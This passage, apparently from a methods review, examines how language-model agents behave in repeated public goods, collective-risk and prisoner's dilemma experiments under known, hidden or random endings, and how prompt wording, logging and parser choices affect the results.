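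The error was harder to notice because empty replies defaulted to defection, the move that the first version's theory predicted. In an auction from the same study, the parser replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2 looked like an ideal bidder even though about 89% of its replies were unusable.

Lorè and colleagues handled the same problem more safely. They found errors in 39 of 19,200 games and left those games out of the main analysis. When they repeated the analysis with the errors replaced by a fixed move, none of their 96 comparisons changed in statistical significance.

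### Checking what the agents knew

A simple test can catch most leaks before any model plays. The researcher generates the prompts for rounds one to ten twice from the same history, once with the program's length set to 10 rounds and once with it set to 20. If the last round is properly hidden, the two sets should be identical. If they differ, some part of the program is passing the length to the agents. The test can't detect a model's guess based on training text, or a clue that appears at both lengths, such as several earlier games of equal length in the same context.

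During the games, the program should save every prompt exactly as sent, every raw reply, and the reason each reply ended, because a summary log can omit data that the analysis needs. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study, the raw records showed that models bluffed in 58% to 67% of the relevant moves in the bluffing game with reworded prompts. The first version of the study had reported that the rewording eliminated bluffing, because the log for those games lacked history that the analysis code needed and the code turned the missing data into zeros.

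Asking agents how long they expect the game to last is the most direct way to learn what they believe, but the question could affect their play. Zelmer found that people contributed less after experimenters asked what they expected others to do, and a question about the ending would also draw attention to it. The researcher can avoid this by copying the saved prompt from, for example, round three, seven or ten and asking the copy, so that the answer never enters the game.

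Asking the model for the chance of another round is more useful than asking for the total number of rounds, because the chance can be compared directly with δ*. The researcher should ask many times, since one reply is only one sample of the model's possible answers. Even if the answers are consistent, the model may produce the estimate only when asked, without it influencing contributions.

Researchers can also use saved prompts to test whether an agent treats a round as the last, without relying on the model's own account. Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions with the history held fixed, changing only the text just before the move, to find out how messages affected the choice. A study of endings could similarly replay round ten with no total, as "round 10 of 10" and as "round 10 of 20". If contributions with no total resemble those in "round 10 of 10" and not those in "round 10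 of 20", the agent is probably treating round ten as the last. Lorè and colleagues read the probability of each move directly from the model. Where a company doesn't provide those probabilities, researchers can repeat each prompt many times instead.

Agents' written reasoning can also provide evidence of when they expect the game to end. Researchers can search it for phrases such as "last round", "final round" and "rounds remaining", but someone has to read the matches, because "we don't know the last round" and "this must be the last round" both contain "last round". The reasoning categories in *Corrupted by Reasoning* include reputation, risk and equilibrium strategy but not the expected end of the game, so a researcher who reused them would need to add a category for it.

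Searching a model's output for mentions of the last round is more informative if the search also covers games with a known horizon. If the model often mentions the last round when the horizon is known, and never when it is hidden, it probably isn't guessing the end. If it mentions the last round in neither condition, the search reveals little, especially when researchers can't see the model's full reasoning.

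### False statements about the length

If each round really has a 90% chance of being followed by another, only 39% of games reach round ten, so a researcher needs to run about 103 games to observe 40 groups in that round. Telling the models about the 90% chance but running every game for ten rounds would avoid the extra games, but the stated chance would be false.

Something similar may have happened in *The Memory Curse*, which describes a 99% chance of another round, up to a maximum of 500. At that probability, games last about 100 rounds on average and only about 1 in 150 reaches round 500, so about five of the main experiment's 756 runs should have lasted that long. But the paper also describes every interaction as consisting of 500 rounds, and it reports 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 756 times 500. This suggests that the program ran every game to the maximum regardless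 of the stated probability, though this would need to be checked against the published code. Telling agents 99% when the true chance was 100% until round 500 probably made little difference to their choices before then, but the results would still not be evidence from games that ended at random.

Telling agents that a game ends at random when it always lasts ten rounds may not distort their play much if they believe the stated probability. In an honest game, the random draw doesn't depend on what the players do, so the groups that reach round ten are an ordinary sample of all groups, and running every group to round ten would produce similar choices there. Agents are less likely to believe the probability if they can see several earlier games that all lasted exactly ten rounds, since an honest game with a 90% chance of continuing after each round has only a 4% chance of lasting exactly ten.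 Published transcripts could also enter the training text of later models, which might then learn to distrust the probabilities in such experiments. That risk is plausible but unproven. A false prompt also makes the study harder to interpret and repeat.

Researchers can recover much of the lost data without deceiving the agents. They can draw the game lengths in advance and use the same set for every model, as long as they keep the short games. They can also have the agents play in blocks of ten rounds. The researcher would explain in the prompt that each round that counts has a 90% chance, decided by a random draw, of being followed by another, and that the agents will learn only after the block whether the game had already ended. Any rounds played after it ended earn nothing, and if it has not ended, another block follows. Every group then plays at least ten rounds, and the 90% chance stays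 the same. However, this rule is more complicated, and some models may misunderstand it.

For most studies, running more games in which agents are told the true probability is simpler than giving them a false one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 in total for their 1,855 games and some additional tests, so saving the cost of a hundred extra games is a weak reason to misstate the probability.

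## What language models do under known, withheld and random endings

At least two public goods experiments have given language models different information about when the game would end. Teo's used groups of four, and Hu and colleagues' used groups of ten. Several other tests used the two-player prisoner's dilemma, so their results may not carry over to groups. A recent experiment with a collective target had no hidden ending, but it tested newer models, one of which nearly always stopped contributing in the last round.

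### Ten known rounds against an 80% chance of another

The models in Teo's experiment all belong to Qwen 2.5, a family the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. They have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Some are base models, and others have had instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests.

Teo compared endings using a subset of these models and the four-player game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. One prompt described "a 4-person decision task over 10 rounds". Another described a series of rounds "with no fixed end announced in advance" and gave an 80% chance of another round after each one. Selfish players contribute nothing in the 10-round game. In the game with a random ending, they can either contribute nothing or sustain full contribution, because the chance of another round (δ = 0.8) is above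 the threshold of 0.5 for these payoffs.

The 32B instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more (9% to 17% of the endowment) with random stopping, depending on the temperature. Smaller instruction-tuned models and base models of every size contributed about the same under both endings.

Teo also added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt for the ten-round game. A selfish player would contribute nothing at that point, and people usually contribute less. The 32B model contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treated the exception as noise because it did not replicate.

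His main experiment also supports this. Every prompt gave the game's length as ten rounds, yet instruction-tuned models with neutral instructions still contributed a good deal in round ten.

| Player | Average contribution in round 10 (of 20 tokens) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 |
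| People | 3.0 |

The 32B model came closest to the human figure but still contributed more than twice as much.

### The kind of game or the current round

Teo explains these results with level-k theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without any strategy and a player at each higher level gives the best response to players one level below. In his account, a model retrieves a level that its training has tied to the kind of game in the prompt, then keeps to that level throughout. A game of fixed length and a game that may always continue are different kinds, so the 32B model contributes different amounts in them. Reaching round ten doesn't change the kind of game, so the contribution stays the same.

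The levels fit the public goods game poorly. In a single round, a payoff-maximising player contributes nothing, no matter what the others do, so levels 1, 2 and 3 all make the same choice. But the more important claim, that the kind of game matters and the current round doesn't, can be true even if the levels don't apply.

The difference in expected length doesn't explain the result. At δ = 0.8 a game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the game with a known ending. If longer games encourage contributions, the shorter length should have lowered contributions under random stopping, so the true effect of the ending could be larger than the one Teo measured.

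The prompt's wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. The prompt for the known game contains the number 10 twice, and 10 tokens is half the endowment. A model whose answers shift towards numbers in its prompt might contribute closer to 10 for that reason alone. Known games of 5 and 20 rounds would test this, because a model that responds only to the kind of game should contribute the same in both.

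A third prompt withheld the horizon. It placed the task "over a series of rounds" without giving a number of rounds or a probability. Comparing it with the other two would show whether announcing ten rounds lowers contributions or announcing an 80% chance raises them, but Teo prints the prompt without reporting a separate result for it.

He also doesn't state how many rounds or groups he ran to compare endings, or give a margin of error for the gap of 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. The prompts he prints for this comparison are all for round one. If he collected only first-round choices, the gap is a difference in opening contributions. People in the similar experiment by Anderson and colleagues showed no such difference. If the program really stopped games at random, only 13% would have reached round ten, so the average under random stopping would come mostly from early rounds. If every game ran for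 ten rounds, the stated probability was false.

The prompt printed for the final-round test describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final round. Those two rounds may only be an example, but Teo presents the prompts as exact copies of what the agents received. If a model did see this text, it had reason to doubt the announcement, because the results of seven rounds were missing. In the main experiment, the prompts for instruction-tuned models never state the current round. An agent could tell that it was in round ten only from the history, whose last line described round nine, so some of the models that kept contributing may not have noticed that they had reached the end.

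Teo also concludes from the main experiment that the models don't revise their choices as they see what the others do. In a separate test, he had told each model what the other three players would contribute and asked for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 32B model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature, and the 1.5B model added 0.12 to 0.23. Since the 32B model's contributions did not decline during the games, Teo infers that it doesn't adjust to the others in this way from round to round.

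A group of conditional cooperators can have flat contributions, so that inference doesn't follow. Suppose each player contributes a fixed amount a, plus b tokens for every token the others contributed on average in the previous round. If b is below 1, contributions settle at a/(1 − b). For the students in Zurich, a was about 1 and b was 0.425, which gives 1.7 tokens, close to the 2 tokens they reached by the end. If b is 0.57, as it was for the 32B model at one temperature, and a is 3.4, contributions settle at 8 tokens, the model's average in round ten. A group that starts at 8 tokens then stays there, even though every player responds to the others in every round. People's contributions decline because they start well above the level where they would settle.

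The evidence that the 32B model distinguishes between the two descriptions is reasonable, but the evidence that it ignores the current round is weaker. Both findings come from one family of models in a single-author working draft. A stronger test would vary the stated continuation probability, δ, and include values below 0.5. A model that reacts only to the kind of game should contribute as much at δ = 0.2 as at δ = 0.9.

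### Known and "indefinite" play in groups of ten

Hu and colleagues ran 108 sessions of ten agents each. They compared a known number of rounds with play described as indefinite, and they placed agents that always contribute among the language models. In round 11 they added the separate one-shot game with 10 tokens. They give no estimate of the effect of the horizon alone on contributions.

The always-contributing agents make such an effect harder to predict. Full contribution can be an equilibrium in an endless game because a defector expects the others to stop contributing, but these agents never stop. Suppose for simplicity that there are ten players, r = 3, endowments are fresh each round, and m of the players always contribute everything. For each token withheld, a defector gains 0.7 immediately and loses 2 − 0.3m in each later round, rather than 2, because those m players keep contributing.

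| Agents that always contribute (m) | Lowest δ at which the others can sustain full contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.78 |
| 7 | None |

With seven such agents, a selfish player has no reason to contribute even if the game never ends, so telling it that play is indefinite should make no difference. The exact thresholds don't apply to Hu's game, where wealth carried over, but unconditional contributors weaken the threat there too. Estimating the horizon effect would therefore require separating sessions by how many of these agents they contained.

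Round 11 allows a cleaner comparison between the two conditions than the first ten rounds do. Agents in both conditions each have 10 tokens and no later rounds, so any difference between them must come from their earlier experience or from what they still believe about the game. Comparing round 10 with round 11 is less informative because the stakes change along with the horizon. An agent could have hundreds of thousands of tokens in round 10 and only 10 in round 11.

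### Strategies at different stopping probabilities

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test needed to check Teo's explanation, though in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. They varied the chance that the game would stop after each round from 1% to 50%. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

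The researchers tested the models on five separate situations instead of whole games, asking for a move in each: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked 50 times per situation and treated the share of cooperative answers as the model's probability of cooperating in that situation. The five probabilities make up a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round, so the researchers could calculate how that strategy would do against any opponent. They called the moves L and R to avoid evoking the prisoner's dilemma.

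Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the partner earned nothing. A defector therefore gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in every later round if cooperation collapses. This makes the threshold δ* 0.5, the same as in Teo's four-player game. A stopping chance of 50% puts δ at that threshold.

Three of the five models did not respond to the stopping chance in any consistent way. Claude gave the same answers at every stopping chance, cooperating except after the other player had exploited it. Llama and GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round, even when the game had a 50% chance of ending right after it. Gemini and GPT-5 did respond, as the table shows.

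| Chance of stopping after each round | Average number of rounds | Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperates in round one | GPT-5 cooperates after exploiting its partner | GPT-5 cooperates after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 90% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 5 | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | 18% | 64% |

Gemini's first move changed in the direction that theory predicts. If the partner either follows the grim trigger or always defects, cooperating in round one breaks even when the chance of a grim-trigger partner is 6% at a stopping chance of 10%, 14% at 20%, and 100% at 50%. Gemini became cautious at a lower stopping chance than this calculation requires, but it clearly distinguished between games of the same kind. GPT-5 almost always cooperated in round one and became less willing to repair broken cooperation only when the game was likely to be short.

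Llama behaved much more as Teo's account would predict. When the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", Llama cooperated in 98% of answers after exploiting its partner and in 56% after both had defected. Both figures fell to zero when the prompt gave a 1% chance of stopping after each round, and they stayed at zero when that chance was 50%. Llama seems to have reacted to the mention of a stopping probability rather than its size.

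According to Pal and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, an older model, defected in every round once its prompt gave a probability of termination, even a very small one. GPT-4o and the other models in the newer study still started by cooperating when given the same information. The direction of random stopping's effect in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another.

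The researchers chose settings that make the models nearly deterministic, so 50 answers to one prompt show only how consistently a model answers that prompt. Other wordings might produce other answers. The experiment also can't show whether the models would stop cooperating in round one if cooperation were no longer an equilibrium, because every stopping chance kept δ at 0.5 or above.

### "10 rounds" and "at least 10 rounds"

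The same researchers also had the models play whole games against one another, using two prompts that differed only in whether they gave the length as "10 rounds" or "at least 10 rounds". Both prompts included the current round number and the full history. The five models played in all 15 pairings, including each model against a copy of itself.

When told the game would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, four of the models still did. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games, so knowing which round was last changed its choice only in that round.

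This is the cleanest end-round effect in these experiments. Neither version showed ordinary decay, so decay can't explain the effect. The prompts are also better matched than Teo's, since both mention ten rounds and neither gives a probability.

GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction, defecting in round ten but not earlier. Against a model that cooperates to the end, defecting in round ten is the best plan and earns 32 points instead of 30. When two copies of GPT-5 played each other, both defected in round ten and earned 28 each. Either copy could have earned 30 by also defecting in round nine, while the other was still cooperating. Stopping after one step was not necessarily a mistake, because the partner's moves were uncertain, but the result shows no sign of cooperation unravelling backward from the last round.

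The other four models cooperated in the last round, passing up a gain that requires no backward induction. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in a known last round is optimal whatever a player believes about its partner. A model that cooperated there may have overlooked the ending, or it may have been willing to give up 2 points to avoid exploiting a partner who had cooperated nine times. We can't distinguish these explanations from the moves alone.

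### Told and withheld lengths in FAIRGAME

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on this question that did not produce a usable answer. The paper introduced software for running games between language models, with a setting that reveals or withholds the number of rounds. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, with three versions of the payoffs and pairs of agents with cooperative or selfish personalities.

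With ten repetitions of each combination, the reported 72,000 decisions correspond to 3,600 games. The models were told the number of rounds in half of these games and not in the other half. That is enough games to detect even a modest average difference, but Buscemi and colleagues give no figure for it and contradict themselves about its direction. The payoffs are penalties, so lower totals generally mean more cooperation. In one passage, they report lower penalties in English when the number of rounds is unknown, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude. Later in the same discussion, they report higher penalties across all settings when the number is unknown, and significant reductions for GPT-4o and Claude in English when it is known.

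The graph of penalties doesn't resolve the contradiction. Its caption refers to whether agents knew their opponent's personality, but according to the experiment's description, they never did. A label may have been mixed up.

The published averages for each round in *FAIRGAME* don't reveal an end-round effect either, because they combine games in which agents were told the length with games in which it was withheld. Total penalties can't locate one because they don't show when agents defected. In the standard version of the payoffs, two agents that cooperate for ten rounds except for one joint defection get 24 points of penalty each instead of 20, whether they defect in round three or round ten. *FAIRGAME* therefore can't support a claim in either direction about how knowing the length affects cooperation.

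A follow-up by the same group, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. It included 2,160 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and as many single-round ones. The agents were again told the number of rounds in half of the games. In half of the games, they exchanged a message before each move.

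The paper plots penalties both for games where agents were told the number of rounds and for games where they weren't, but the differences it tabulates are in message length. The table below, calculated from those tabulated figures, shows how average message length changed when agents knew the number of rounds.

| Language | Llama 4, ten rounds | Llama 4, one round | GPT-4o, ten rounds | GPT-4o, one round |
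|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +6% | +12% | −9% | −9% |
| English | +5% | +3% | −5% | −5% |
| Vietnamese | −3% | −11% | −7% | −8% |

Buscemi and colleagues interpret Llama's longer messages as a sign of planning ahead, and GPT-4o's shorter ones as a more direct style once the time limit is clear. The first interpretation is doubtful because Llama's messages in Arabic and English also grew longer when it was told there was only one round, with no later rounds to plan for. GPT-4o's messages shrank by almost the same percentage in single-round and repeated games. Information about the game's length may simply have changed how the models write.

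The follow-up also tracks cooperation over the ten rounds, averaged across languages and personalities. Llama 4 defected more after the first round when agents could not exchange messages, and GPT-4o's defection rose gradually with or without messages, so neither pattern is specific to the ending.

### An abrupt stop in the collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by Huynh and colleagues, tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20. In its collective-risk game, six players with 40 units each must contribute 120 in total or risk losing what they have kept. Every prompt stated that the game had exactly ten rounds and numbered the current one, for example "Round 3 of 10".

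Qwen3-235B, a later and much larger model from the same family as Teo's models, typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds, but almost all of its agents contributed nothing in the last round. Groups made up only of this model reached the target in 2% of 110 games. Every group would have reached it if each agent had repeated its contribution from round nine.

This was usually a costly mistake, unlike contributing nothing in the last round of an ordinary public goods game. An agent that has contributed 2 units in each of nine rounds has 22 left. If all six agents have done the same, the pool holds 108, and one more contribution of 2 from each meets the target exactly. An agent that expects the other five to do so can contribute 2 and keep 20 for certain. If it contributes nothing, the group misses the target and the agent keeps 22 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of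 disaster. Contributing is better whenever p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a risk of 90%, an agent that contributes nothing keeps only 2.2 units on average.

An agent that expects the others to stop contributing does better by stopping too, because its own 2 units can't bring the group to the target. This might justify Qwen3's stopping when it played with copies of itself, but it also stopped when it played with five scripted partners that had contributed 2 units in every round. In almost every one of those games, the group missed the target by Qwen3's one missing contribution.

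Other models treated the last round differently. When mixed groups needed one more round of equal contributions to reach the target, Qwen3 contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna withheld its contribution mostly when the group didn't need it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing mostly after the group had reached the target. Qwen3 withheld its contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it. Huynh and colleagues conclude that Qwen3's behaviour depends on the round number and not the state of the pool.

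One such agent could make an otherwise successful group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues also recalculated the results of the 323 mixed games with Qwen3 agents in which the group missed the target. If every Qwen3 agent that contributed 0 in the last round had contributed 2 instead, the group would have reached the target in 92% of these games, assuming that all other moves stayed the same.

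These games can't strictly measure an end-round effect, because every agent knew the number of rounds. Still, gradual decay is unlikely to explain why contributions held steady for nine rounds and then fell to zero. Replaying the tenth prompt as "Round 10 of 20", with the target raised to match, would show how much of the drop depends on the announced ending.

### Capability, prompt or game

The results for a known last round range from no response to a complete stop.

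| Study | Game | How the prompt identifies the last round | Behaviour in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Public goods, 4 players | "This is the final round" | Qwen 2.5 32B contributes its usual amount at all temperatures but one |
| Pal and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | States that there are 10 rounds and that this is round 10 | GPT-5 defects; Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperate |
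| Huynh and colleagues | Collective risk, 6 players | "Round 10 of 10" | Qwen3-235B nearly always contributes nothing; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always pays its share |

Teo favours capability as the explanation. He cites *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation across Providers and Generations* (Affonso, 2026), a benchmark in which frontier models switched to defection in the last round of a finite game. Those models are larger than any he tested, so he suggests that backward induction may appear only above 32 billion parameters.

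GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B fit that suggestion, but several other models don't. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Teo's largest model, and it cooperated in every known last round. So did Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among their companies' leading models in 2025. Greater capability may make a last-round drop more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one.

Reasoning before answering doesn't explain which models stopped contributing at the end, either. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, which might explain why it stopped in round ten. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it cooperated. Qwen3-235B ran in a version without a thinking mode and still stopped. Its behavior is also a poor example of strategic skill, because it usually lost far more by stopping than the 2 units it saved. A learned association between last rounds and contributing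 nothing would explain this better than a calculation of payoffs. That would be a retrieved habit of the kind Teo describes, but tied to the round.

Qwen3's rate of dropping out in the last round varied widely between versions of the collective-risk prompt. In the original version, two phrases hinted at an equal split of 2 per round. Deleting them raised Qwen3's average total contribution from 18.4 units to 34.7, and its groups reached the target. Since the rules, the target and the number of rounds stayed the same, a last-round stop isn't a fixed trait of the model. Similar differences in wording could explain why Affonso's frontier models behaved differently from the four models that cooperated to the end in Pal's games.

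The incentives of the three games explain little about when models stop cooperating in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperative partner in the last round raises a player's earnings for that round by 67%, from 3 points to 5. In Teo's game, a player who withholds 8 tokens while the other three each contribute 8 earns 29.6 instead of 24.8, or 19% more. In the collective-risk game, withholding the last 2 units from a group that is just short of the target usually loses money. Based on these incentives, last-round drops should be most common in the prisoner's dilemma and rare in the collective-risk game, but four of the five models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3 stopped contributing in the collective-risk game.

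No single explanation fits all of these results, partly because each study used different models, prompts and games. Running one model through several games with the same description of the ending would separate these influences. Qwen3-235B stopped contributing in the collective-risk game, so it is a good candidate to test in Teo's four-player game, which has no target. If it contributed steadily for nine rounds there and then nothing in "round 10 of 10", but kept contributing in round ten when the length was hidden, the announced ending would be the cause of the drop. If it kept contributing in both versions, something in the collective-risk game or its prompt must have made it stop there.

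## Wording the prompt

Besides the payoffs and the ending, a researcher has to decide what to call the game, whether to give agents a goal, how to describe the other players, how much history to show and whether to ask for reasoning. These choices need not change what a contributed token earns, but several have shifted contributions by more than the difference between known and random endings in Teo's largest model, which was 9% to 17% of the endowment.

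### The name and the setting

People respond strongly to the name of a game. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The payoffs were identical, but about two thirds of the players cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. The name also predicted behaviour far better than the players' reputations did.

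Experiments with language models give the game different names. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* use the academic term "public goods game", Teo's prompts describe a "4-person decision task", and Long and Teplica wrote "a game". Sreedhar and colleagues used "Teamwork Game" in one experiment, which suggests that players ought to contribute. Results obtained under different names aren't directly comparable, even when the payoffs match.

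Backmann and colleagues changed the whole setting, using three moral contexts that each give the agent a role and a reason to contribute. In Contractual Reporting, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, so an agent that holds money back is also lying. In Green Production, competing companies pay for a shared facility that makes a household cleaner environmentally safe. In Privacy Protection, rival AI companies pay into a fund that protects their users. The table compares the rates in these contexts with those in a neutral version, averaged over public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas with partners that always cooperated or always defected.

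| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral contexts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
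| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral contexts, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o3-mini cooperated at the same rate in the neutral version but were 21 points apart in the moral contexts, so a ranking of models based on one wording may not hold under another.

The moral contexts add obligations, so the increase isn't due to wording alone. Most models cooperated most in Contractual Reporting and least in Privacy Protection. Backmann and colleagues suggest that agents treat a business partner better than a competitor, citing earlier work by Lorè and Heydari in which the relationship between players mattered. But Contractual Reporting is also the only context with a signed contract. Keeping the contract and changing "business partner" to "competitor" would show whether the relationship or the contract matters.

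Rewording a prompt without changing its content had little effect in the same study. The researchers wrote three paraphrases for each of two configurations, out of 32, and tested them on only two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation differed from that under the original wording by 1.8 percentage points on average. Deleting the two phrases that nearly doubled Qwen3's contributions in the collective-risk game did change the content, because the phrases hinted at how much to contribute.

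Translating a prompt is riskier than rewording it in the same language. Contributions can differ between languages, as they did between English and Vietnamese in Huynh's earlier experiment, and a translator can accidentally change the task. Someone fluent in each language should check that the goal, payoffs and description of the ending match across versions. Such a check would have caught the contradictory instructions in Han's Arabic and Chinese prompts.

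### Stating a goal

An instruction to maximise payoffs affects how results can be interpreted. An agent told to maximise its own total is following instructions correctly when it contributes nothing in a known last round, whereas the same choice by an agent with no stated goal is evidence about its default behaviour.

The goal must also specify whose payoff counts. "Maximise total reward" could mean the agent's own total or the group's, and these require opposite choices in any game with r between 1 and N. Most models in Huynh's collective-risk game contributed less at zero risk when the prompt specified that only their own payoff mattered, which suggests that they had not already been playing for their own payoff alone.

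Prompts differ in whether they give agents a goal. Those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately state none. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* gives a 99% chance of another round, points out that the other player will see each action and may react to it, and concludes: "Therefore, your goal is to maximize your total payoff in the long run". This supplies much of the argument for cooperating in a repeated game. Contributions under that prompt are therefore evidence of what agents do after the value of reciprocity has been explained to them. Agents that receive only the rules might behave differently.

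A study of endings should keep the goal the same in the known-ending and hidden-ending versions. An explicit selfish goal can test whether a model works out what to do in the last round. Leaving the goal out lets the researcher see how the model behaves without one.

### Playing "another AI agent" or yourself

Long and Teplica tested how much the description of the other player matters. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, in two-player games with 10 points per round and 20 announced rounds. In one condition, the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other, they falsely named the model itself as the other player, telling GPT-4o, for example, that it was playing GPT-4o.

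The researchers also gave each model a collective instruction ("Prioritize collective welfare"), a selfish one ("Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff") or no instruction beyond the rules. The models played 100 games in each condition for each of the nine pairs of instructions. In Study 1, the program repeated the rules and the other player's identity every round, and the models gave their reasoning before contributing.

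Study 2 used the same models, payoffs and instruction pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrased the prompts, the program no longer repeated the rules or the identity, and the models replied with a number only. The table covers pairs in which both players had the same instructions, and shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Neutral, Study 1 | Neutral, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
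|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, the identity label appeared to make collective agents less generous and selfish agents more generous. A change of almost 3 points is about 30% of the endowment. Long and Teplica suggest that collective agents might be wary that a partner with similar abilities would defect, but this explanation is a guess because the models rarely discussed playing themselves.

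Long and Teplica's figures for Study 2 support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the effects were conserved, though less pronounced. Across the four models and nine instruction pairs, the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. The direction reversed in 14 of the 36 comparisons, although many of those shifts were small enough to be noise.

### Why the cause can't be identified

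GPT-4o's shift under selfish instructions fell by 2.84 points between the two studies. The researchers made all three changes together, so the data can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of the other two. The new wording could account for the whole decrease, or each change could account for about a third. The new wording could even have increased the shift by 1 point while removing the reasoning reduced it by 3.84.

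Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning hints that the repetition mattered, at least occasionally. The model mentioned a "reminder" 125 times across 41 rounds, and in one game it wrote "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". It also sometimes mistook the repeated rules for a message from a human who wanted it to reconsider. This happened only in the named condition. It was too rare among the 18,000 rounds of Study 1 to explain an average shift of several points.

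Another possible explanation is a missing instruction. The Study 1 prompt for selfish, named agents in the appendix lacks the selfish instruction, although the description of the method includes it. If the agents received the printed version, Study 1 compared unnamed agents told to be selfish with named agents that had no stated goal. That could explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 contributed between 1.2 and 4.2 points more in the named condition whenever their own instructions were supposed to be selfish. It could also explain why the increase almost vanished in Study 2, where the printed prompts do contain the instruction. Llama's results fit less well, since it contributed less in the named condition in two of three cases. Checking the published code should show whether the omission is only a printing error.

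Study 2's prompts confound identity with competitive language. Unnamed agents played "against another AI" and had an "opponent", while named agents played "with" their partner and read that "everyone" starts with 0 points. If competitive language lowers contributions, it would have lowered them in the unnamed condition, so it can't explain why GPT-4o and Claude mostly contributed less in the named condition.

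Separating the three changes requires a 2 × 2 × 2 design, which includes every combination of them.

| Wording | Rules and identity repeated each round | Reasoning requested | Run by Long and Teplica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Study 1 |
| Original | Yes | No | No |
| Original | No | Yes | No |
| Original | No | No | No |
| Rephrased | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rephrased | Yes | No | No |
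| Rephrased | No | Yes | No |
| Rephrased | No | No | Study 2 |

The researcher would run every row with both identity labels, changing only the name of the other player, and calculate the shift the label causes in each row. To measure how requesting reasoning affects that shift, the researcher would take the average shift over the four rows with reasoning and subtract the average over the four without. Both sets of four contain the same mix of wordings and reminders, so those can't bias the comparison. The researcher could also calculate the effects of the wording and the reminders from the same rows.

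The design can also detect effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, reminders might matter only when a model reasons about them. Removing the reminders would then change the shift in the rows with reasoning but not in the rows without it.

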